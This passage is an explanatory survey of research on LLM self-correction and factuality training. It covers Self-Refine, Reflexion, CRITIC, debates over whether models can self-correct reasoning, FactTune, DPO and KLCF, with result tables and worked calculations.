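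On WebQS, calling the tool on a random 8.5% of the questions should give about 19.5% accuracy, and the model scored 19.3%. Its choices of when to call the tool brought no visible benefit, although it made too few calls for a firm conclusion. On the questions where it asked for help, it got only 17.1% right even with the tool, compared with 26.3% when it made calls on every question. It seems to have picked questions that were also hard to answer with the tool. Recognising a hard question is part of knowing one's limits, but it helps little if the tool can't answer the question either.

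Comparing a model with a random baseline still can't show whether it knows its own limits or just has a good sense of which questions are hard for any model. To find out, researchers would need to record which questions each model answers correctly without tools, and test whether its requests for help match that record better than predictions from a system that sees only the question. Qian and colleagues collected such a record to measure tool overuse, but they didn't make this comparison.

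## Self-correction: having a model criticise and rewrite its answer

A model that rates its answer as likely to be wrong can withhold it, call a tool, or try self-correction, in which it criticises the answer and then rewrites it. Chain-of-Verification is one example, limited to checking facts. The general method applies to any kind of output, but it can make an answer worse if the model changes something that was already right.

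### The loop of answer, critique and revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and then rewrites it using that feedback. The rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The last two steps repeat until the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed, up to a maximum of four rounds.

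The method needs no training, but its prompts include worked examples of good feedback, which identifies the part to change and suggests how to change it. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its feedback, it described this as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

The table shows GPT-4's results on seven tasks. The first three rows give the percentage of comparisons that each version won, excluding ties. The other rows give percentage scores.

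| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

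The researchers also compared some outputs themselves, without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised conversational replies 48% of the time and the originals 20% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time.

Specific feedback mattered more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 when it revised without any feedback. When it rewrote programs to run faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

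Later rounds can also undo earlier improvements. In one example, the model rated its four attempts at an acronym 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because a change that helped in one respect hurt in another. On this task, the system therefore returns its highest-rated attempt instead of the last one.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Mathematics was the exception in the Self-Refine results, and Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about 25% of the solutions were wrong. Even if it had criticised only wrong solutions, it would have missed at least three-quarters of them.

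A model that is told which of its answers are wrong still has to find and fix the mistakes. When the researchers allowed revisions only of wrong answers, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.2% and GPT-3.5's from 64.1% to 68.9%. ChatGPT therefore fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 fixed about 13%.

The researchers also read 35 cases from mathematics and programming in which revision had failed to help. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model carry out good feedback badly, so the rewriting step rarely caused the failure. The researchers read 35 successful cases as well, and in some of these the model made a good revision from partly incorrect feedback.

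A weaker model can also fail at the rewriting. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, often repeated its answer or invented a conversation instead of revising the answer, even when the researchers supplied the feedback.

### Recognising a flaw and describing it

A model may also give a flawed answer a low score but be unable to describe the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this gap at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They studied critiques mainly as a way to help people check outputs that are hard to judge.

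Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. They trained models on human examples of five skills: writing a summary, deciding whether a summary has flaws, describing a flaw, deciding whether a criticism is valid, and improving a summary. In one example, the model's summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the kingdom was in a video game, and the revised summary added that the game was Minecraft.

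Human labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than those who didn't. When another person had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, labellers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of labellers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with critiques and 73% without), so they didn't simply accept whatever the model suggested.

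The largest models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, while the smallest gained little or nothing. But using a critique worked better than simply asking for a better summary only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

To compare skills on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how good the chosen summary was under three conditions:

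- Generation: the model writes one summary.
- Discrimination: the model writes two summaries and picks the one it considers less likely to have flaws.
- Critique: the model writes two summaries and criticises each, and the summary with the less serious valid criticism wins. People decide which criticisms are valid and how serious they are.

On every task that the models could do at all, they were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at writing good answers. A model could therefore improve its output by choosing between two of its own answers, which suggests that it could recognise some flaws it had failed to avoid. These models were trained on human judgements of flaws, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot can choose as well as they did.

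On summaries, the models were also better at discrimination than at critique, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. Alternatively, they suggest, models that learned from human summaries might recognise a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without being able to identify it.

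Discrimination also did better than critique on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. This design favours critique because the person checking the critiques filters out the model's bad guesses.

### Adding signals from outside

The loop can also use information that the model didn't produce. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try next, and the prompt for the next attempt includes up to three of these notes.

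They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula or cooling a tomato in the fridge. The simulation indicates when a task is complete. The agent gave up and wrote a note if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 further attempts. An agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven.

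In Reflexion's test on 100 HotpotQA questions, the system told the agent after each attempt whether its answer matched the answer key, and the agent tried again only if it was wrong. When the agent also had the relevant Wikipedia text, it got 39% of the questions wrong at first, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. Written reflections raised accuracy by eight points more than simply showing the agent its previous attempt. But a system answering real questions would have no answer key to determine when to stop.

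*Reflexion* also reports 91% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On programming tasks, the agent can write and run its own tests. Running the code provides outside information, but what the tests check still depends on the model.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools for checking its answer. For factual questions, the model searches Google, compares the results with its answer, and writes a critique and a correction, for up to three rounds. For mathematics, it writes a program and receives its output. The table gives ChatGPT's results. The first three rows are F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and the last two are accuracy.

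| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool | With the tool, revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

On the factual questions, search produced most of the gain. Without search, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, improved very little. Some of the benefit may come from simply having search results, rather than from using them to check a draft. On HotpotQA, a method that searched while composing its first answer scored 50.2.

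The mathematics results give less support to Gou and colleagues' conclusion that outside feedback is crucial. ChatGPT kept most of its gain without the tool. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% after self-correction, both with and without the tool.

The last column shows ChatGPT's scores when the researchers used the answer key to revise only wrong answers. These scores are about four to six points higher than with the same tools alone, so even with a search engine or a code interpreter, the model had been changing some right answers to wrong ones.

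### Reasoning without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier gains in reasoning had depended on using the answer key to keep correct answers from being revised. They defined intrinsic self-correction as revision that relies only on the model's own abilities. They repeated earlier experiments with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of review and revision.

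| Model and test | First answer | Key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

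Every score rose with the answer key, but without it neither round of self-correction raised any score above the first answer's. Llama 2 70B did even worse, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

On CommonSenseQA, nearly all of the improvement with the answer key could have come from the key itself, without any useful critique. This multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge has five options per question. A program that guessed at random after each wrong answer, never repeating an option, would correct half of the wrong answers on average with two extra guesses. This would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to its actual 89.7%, and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above its actual 85.5%.

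GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. It changed its answers much more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

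"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also criticises how earlier studies measured the benefit of self-correction. Self-correction calls the model several times, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. The paper tests a related method in which copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's solutions to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per question, this method reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

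An unclear first prompt can also exaggerate the gain from self-correction. In one Self-Refine task, the model wrote text from 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use all of them, but the feedback identified any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, ChatGPT's first answers covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after revision. Revising these better first answers with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

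### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then revises its answers, spoiling 10% of the right ones and correcting 15% of the wrong ones. It loses 7 right answers and gains 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 67.5%. Accuracy falls even though the model corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones, because it started with 70 right answers and only 30 wrong ones.

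If a is the accuracy before revision, s the share of right answers spoiled and r the share of wrong answers repaired, the new accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, or equivalently if

a < r / (r + s)

In the example, r/(r + s) is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. A model that started at 50% would therefore improve to 52.5%. The condition gets harder to meet as a model's initial accuracy rises. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, revision helps only if the model repairs wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

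Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this calculation to repeated rounds. If r and s stay the same, accuracy after t rounds is

Aₜ = U − αᵗ(U − A₀)

where A₀ is the starting accuracy, U = r/(r + s) and α = 1 − r − s. In the example, α is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to U.

| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
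|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 64.2% | 60% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 55.8% | 60% |

The limit, U, is also the threshold for a gain, and it doesn't depend on the model's starting accuracy. The researchers call U an upper bound, but if a model starts above U, its accuracy falls to U.

The equation also shows why an answer key changes the result so much. If the key prevents the model from revising right answers, s is 0 and the limit becomes 100%. The model that starts at 70% would then reach 74.5% after one round and 86.7% after five, even though it would be no better at repairing mistakes.

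Yang and colleagues estimated r and s from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight test sets. They report that the predictions closely matched the results. They only repeated the question after each answer, so the match doesn't show that the equation holds for detailed critiques. The assumption of constant rates may also fail on other tasks. For example, if some questions are too hard for the model, the repair rate should drop as the model fixes the easier ones. The researchers warn that real self-correction can be much more complex than their theory.

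### Prompts that don't suggest an error

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that Huang and colleagues had used unsuitable settings. Some of the earlier experiments ran at temperature 1, where a model that is more likely to call its answer correct than incorrect will still sometimes call it incorrect by chance.

When Liu and colleagues kept the first answers fixed and raised the temperature only for the review and revision, GPT-3.5 did worse, while GPT-4 was hardly affected. They think this is because GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its reasons, whereas GPT-4 reasoned first, which made its verdict less random.

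They also objected to the wording of the prompts, because "Find problems with your answer" suggests that there are problems to find. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When asked to find problems, it changed its answer to "tropical forest" because snakes live there too. It kept "field" when the prompt neutrally asked it to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer.

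The researchers tested three sets of prompts at temperature 0 on six benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Check whether correct or incorrect | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

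The wording clearly matters. Asking the models to find problems lowered the scores of three of the four by about 6 to 12 points. Neutral wording raised every average, but only by about 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the gains were uneven. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA but only from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, which is one more correct answer if the set had the usual 1,221 questions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, revision with neutral wording barely changed GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy. Huang and colleagues had also tried the model at temperature 0 with the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds, its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than at first on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a net loss of one answer out of 200 on each test. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same version of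 GPT-4-Turbo gained half a point on each test.

Even a real gain from self-correction may come from extra reasoning rather than from checking. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered immediately and 75.92% when it then gave reasons, reached a verdict and answered again. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned step by step the first time, with no revision. Liu and colleagues accept this comparison and describe self-correction as similar to other prompting methods that give the model more text to work from.

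They also report much larger gains for some Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 73.7% to 85.4% on average over three benchmarks. But its first answers on GSM8K were right only 74.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version. Something unusual may have made its first answers worse, and almost any second attempt might have fixed the problem, since even the "find problems" prompt raised its GSM8K score to 86.2%.

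### Training models to correct themselves as they write

A model can also correct itself while working out its answer, without a separate review step. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "however" partway through and then change their approach. Reinforcement learning can encourage this without anyone writing examples of good critiques, because rewarding correct final answers makes checking more common if checking produces more of them. This still requires an answer key, but during training rather than when the model is in use.

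In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who used reinforcement learning specifically to teach self-correction. They also describe DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which developed self-evaluating behaviour when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model repairs a mistake or avoids it, so higher accuracy after such training doesn't measure self-correction.

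To measure self-correction more directly, Silver and colleagues planted errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserted a mistake, such as changing an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. The first model then continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In the overtime example, Llama 3.3 70B used 1.5 in its calculation, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem.

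The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, the altered opening came from another model.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
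| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

The reasoning models R1 and QwQ recovered best from errors at the start of their own answers, and R1 lost only about seven points. The larger non-reasoning models still solved more than 40% of the problems, which Silver and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning training strengthens an ability models already have. The smallest models usually failed to recover.

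When QwQ had to continue a solution that another model had begun, it often didn't adopt its usual self-checking style, and its accuracy fell to 24.0%. R1 didn't have this problem. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show why R1 was more robust.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* found that a model can write down serious doubts and still end with high confidence, so counting the word "wait" would be a poor test of self-correction. The planted errors are more useful because they show whether the model still reaches the correct final answer.

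However, the planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Many of them contradict a number or phrase in the question, and the model under test might never have made them itself. Silver and colleagues propose a harder test that uses wrong steps to which the model itself assigns a high probability. They couldn't run it because the services they used to access the models didn't provide token probabilities.

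## Factuality training: using the model's own confidence as the signal

Self-correction is meant to repair an answer after the model has written it. Researchers can also use a model's judgement of its answers during training, so that its first answers contain fewer false statements. This can work if the model sometimes fails to state facts it has learned, as Llama 65B seemed to do in the Chain-of-Verification experiments.

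Pretraining may contribute to this gap. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A model that almost always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but its loss would be high whenever the training text contained any other answer. The loss is lower if the model spreads its probability over many wordings and several cities, including wrong ones. Sampling from these probabilities will sometimes produce a wrong city, even if Paris is the most probable.

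If a model tends to be more confident in true statements than in false ones, developers can use its confidence to choose which of its answers to reinforce. This is much cheaper than paying people to check facts. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000.

### Scoring answers in FactTune

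FactTune, the method in that paper, ranks a model's answers by how truthful they seem and uses the rankings for preference training. For biographies, the researchers sampled ten answers about each person at temperature 1, and GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims. They then compared two ways of scoring the claims:

- In the reference route, a small fact-checking model looks for support in the person's Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
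- In the confidence route, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a language model answers the question 20 times. The claim's score depends on how well these answers agree, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.

The researchers tried two measures of agreement. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth. When asked for the year separately, the model answers "1955" 70% of the time and "1953" 30% of the time. The first measure is the share of the most common answer, which is 0.7. The second is the chance that two independent answers match, which is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

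Under both measures, a biography with the wrong year gets the same score for that claim as one with the right year, because the score only reflects how stable the model's answers to this question are. Training on confidence therefore mainly teaches the model which topics to write about.

For any two answers to the same prompt, FactTune marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten answers give 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set provide 12,960 pairs, minus any ties.

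### Learning from pairs with direct preference optimisation

FactTune trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

and training reduces the average loss over all the pairs. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one.
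- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability from the reference model, a fixed copy from before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the value inside σ is ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, so σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change reduces the loss to 0.63, so pushing the probabilities further apart can still reduce it more. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting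 point.

DPO's formula has no term for truth, so it favours the preferred answer as a whole, including any false claims in it. *Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with this by having the model learn only from the correct facts in preferred answers and the incorrect content in rejected ones. The labels come from a separate annotator that checks each sentence for hallucinations, so the method isn't self-evaluation.

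### Confidence compared with Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues tested FactTune on biographies and medical questions, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. The table shows the average number of right and wrong facts per answer, and the share that were right. For the confidence rows, they measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that matched the most common one. The other confidence measure gave similar results.

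| Model and scoring route | Biographies: right | Wrong | Share right | Medical: right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, before FactTune | 13.5 | 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama 1, confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama 2, before FactTune | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
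| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama 2, confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |

Wikipedia scoring and confidence scoring both raised the share of correct facts in every test. With Wikipedia scoring, the models gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. Confidence scoring removed almost as many correct facts as wrong ones from Llama 1's biographies, an average of 3.8 and 4.1 respectively. The model's confidence still helped, because dropping facts at random would have left the share unchanged. On medical questions, confidence scoring also added correct facts, but it removed far fewer errors than Wikipedia scoring did.

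The test favours the Wikipedia route, because the researchers measured the results with the same automatic fact-checker they had used to choose that route's training pairs. They therefore had people check some of the answers for the preprint, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). By their count, the Wikipedia route raised the share of correct facts in Llama 1's biographies from 58.2% to 84.6%, so the improvement was real. The human check didn't include the confidence route.

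Training on the model's own confidence helped less when the model was already a chatbot. In the published version of the paper, it raised the factual accuracy of Llama 2's chat version from 77.4% to 79.5% on biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% on medical questions.

### Self-Alignment for Factuality, step by step

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, replaced agreement among samples with P(True). They argued that agreement still depends on how well the model generates answers, whereas asking it to judge a claim might draw on its knowledge more directly. For biographies, the method has five steps:

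1. The model writes 30 candidate biographies of a person, with five examples in the prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims and writes a question for each.
3. An evaluator built on the same model sees each question with the claim as its proposed answer, and gives P(True).
4. The average P(True) over the claims becomes the biography's score.
5. The highest-scoring biographies become the preferred answers and the rest become the rejected ones. The model then trains on the pairs with DPO.

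In the paper's example, a biography of the baseball player Jesse Foppert contains four claims: he was a Major League pitcher (scored 0.87), he was born on July 20, 1980 (0.10), he was born in Los Angeles (0.08), and he was born in Pennsylvania (0.95). If these were its only claims, the biography would score 0.50. Unlike FactTune's confidence score, P(True) applies to the claim itself, so a wrong date can lower the score even when the model would usually give the right date.

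For Llama 1, Zhang and colleagues labeled the top 30% of each person's candidate biographies as preferred. This gives 9 preferred and 21 rejected, or up to 189 pairs per person. For Llama 2, they labeled the top half as preferred, which gives up to 225 pairs. The training set covered only 50 people, so nearly all of the variety came from repeated sampling.

The evaluator had two versions. The untuned version was the original model, given a True/False prompt and some examples. Because it was overconfident, the researchers also trained a tuned version on about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They built the training data much as Kadavath and colleagues had for P(IK), from 30 attempts at each question, but they labeled each individual answer True or False. A separate program set these labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

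The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models. The first two columns are from TruthfulQA. The short-answer score is the share of answers that were both true and informative, so a model can't score well by declining to answer.

| Model and training | Multiple choice | Short answers | Biographies: right facts | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, original | 25.6% | 26.9% | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
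| Llama 1, FactTune confidence | – | – | 11.0 | 21.3 | 30.9% |
| Llama 1, untuned evaluator | 36.6% | 41.5% | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| Llama 1, tuned evaluator | 45.5% | 45.8% | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
| Llama 2, original | 28.9% | 39.0% | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Llama 2, FactTune confidence | – | – | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| Llama 2, untuned evaluator | 43.2% | 41.1% | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| Llama 2, tuned evaluator | 44.1% | 53.4% | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

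Zhang and colleagues report improvements of about 13 points on multiple choice and 4 on biographies, which match their method's lead over the best competing method. The gains over the original models were larger, at 19.9 and 15.2 points on multiple choice and 7.6 and 6.0 on biographies.

The biographies still contained more wrong facts than right ones. Llama 2's had more wrong facts after training than before (14.4 against 12.7), and their share of right facts rose only because the number of right facts grew faster. FactTune did worse here than in its own paper, possibly because it had so few training prompts.

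The multiple-choice gain seems to come mostly from transferring a skill the evaluator already had, and doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned to answer better. For these questions, the preference training taught the model to give True/False verdicts, and it then chose the option with the highest P(True). Before any preference training, the tuned Llama 2 evaluator chose the right option 44.0% of the time on a slightly larger set of TruthfulQA questions.

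### How much of the signal is the model's own

The untuned evaluator is the fairer test of self-evaluation, because nobody had trained it on checked answers. Using it raised multiple-choice scores by 11.0 points for Llama 1 and 14.3 for Llama 2, but biography scores by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. Llama 1's biographies also became shorter, with fewer right and fewer wrong facts. For Llama 2, most of the gains on short answers and biographies appeared only with the tuned evaluator.

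Even the 14-point gain in multiple-choice accuracy is puzzling, because the untuned Llama 2 evaluator did about as well as guessing when the researchers tested it on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.51). Some of the gain may have come from practice with the True/False format. The researchers could have measured how much by training on random verdicts.

Tuning raised the evaluator's AUROC on all five multiple-choice datasets, for example from 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonSenseQA and from 0.53 to 0.60 on medical exam questions. The tuning data didn't include the prompts used for the biographies, so the evaluator had to apply what it had learned to new claims. But the labels for the tuning came from a large set of reference answers, so the method's best results don't show what a model can achieve with its own judgement alone.

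On Llama 2, agreement among samples worked about as well as the untuned evaluator. When the researchers preferred the largest group of matching answers, the model scored 42.5% on multiple choice and 42.3% on short answers, compared with 43.2% and 41.1% with the untuned evaluator. So asking the model directly had no clear advantage until the researchers trained it to judge.

GPT-3.5 split the biographies into clear questions but didn't decide which claims were true. In FactTune, Tian and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a program picked out names and other key phrases and the model filled them in again. This raised the share of correct facts in Llama 1's biographies from 69.6% to 74.2%, compared with 81.9% when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. More than half of the larger gain therefore depended on GPT-3.5.

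FactTune's results for Llama 2 aren't strictly self-evaluation either. The researchers took all the confidence samples from Llama 1, so Llama 2 was trained on an older model's confidence.

A confidence signal cannot supply facts that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of Llama 2's remaining errors on TruthfulQA and found that missing knowledge was one of the main causes. For example, when asked to complete the name of a Californian city that begins with "Los" and is named after a spring, the model answered "Los Angeles" instead of "Los Banos".

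### Reinforcement learning with checked facts

DPO can use a fixed set of answers that researchers score once. In most reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and a program scores each one, so the scoring has to be fast. Looking up every claim in an outside source is slow, so the model's own confidence is an attractive substitute.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead checked facts before training began. In their method, KLCF, the base model first writes eight answers to each question. One program extracts the claims, and another checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model to score new claims without looking anything up.

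During reinforcement learning, a new answer earns three main rewards:

- Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- Precision is the number of checklist facts stated correctly, divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted.
- Truthfulness is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to the answer's claims.

If a checklist has ten facts and an answer states five correctly, contradicts one and omits four, recall is 0.5 and precision is 5/6. The researchers got their best balance by giving truthfulness half the weight and the other two a quarter each. They also added smaller rewards for readability and format and a penalty for excessive length.

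KLCF keeps the idea that a model should express what it already knows, but replaces self-judgement with outside checks. It takes candidate facts from the base model and uses Wikipedia to decide which ones to accept. Li and colleagues describe training as free of outside retrieval, but this is true only of the reinforcement learning stage. Preparing the checks took about 20 hours, though researchers can reuse them in later training runs.

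Other recent methods still reward a model for its own confidence. Li and colleagues tested one of these, Intuitor, on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. On LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, Intuitor raised precision from 0.760 to 0.774, while recall fell slightly from 0.403 to 0.397. KLCF raised precision to 0.783 and recall to 0.668. Li and colleagues say most methods that use factuality rewards still rely on outside retrieval.

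### Whether models gain accuracy by saying less

As with Chain-of-Verification, the share of correct facts may rise partly because the model writes less. Omitting every doubtful fact may suit a medical chatbot, but an answer with only two facts is of little use to someone who needed twenty. Li and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-14B separately with several rewards and measured each version's precision and recall. In the table, recall reflects how many supported facts the answers contain, up to a target number. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

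| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| The model's own P(True) | 0.498 | 0.567 | 0.232 | 0.718 | 8.6% |
| Share of claims that Wikipedia supports | 0.532 | 0.473 | 0.634 | 0.690 | 54.7% |
| KLCF, truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |
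| KLCF, checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
| KLCF, all three rewards | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |

With P(True) as the signal, precision rose on both tests, but recall on LongFact fell by more than 60% and the judge rarely preferred the shorter answers. Li and colleagues ran this version as a comparison for their own method, so it may understate how well P(True) can work. But the pattern matches FactTune's shorter biographies and the results of Zhang and colleagues with Llama 1 and the untuned evaluator.

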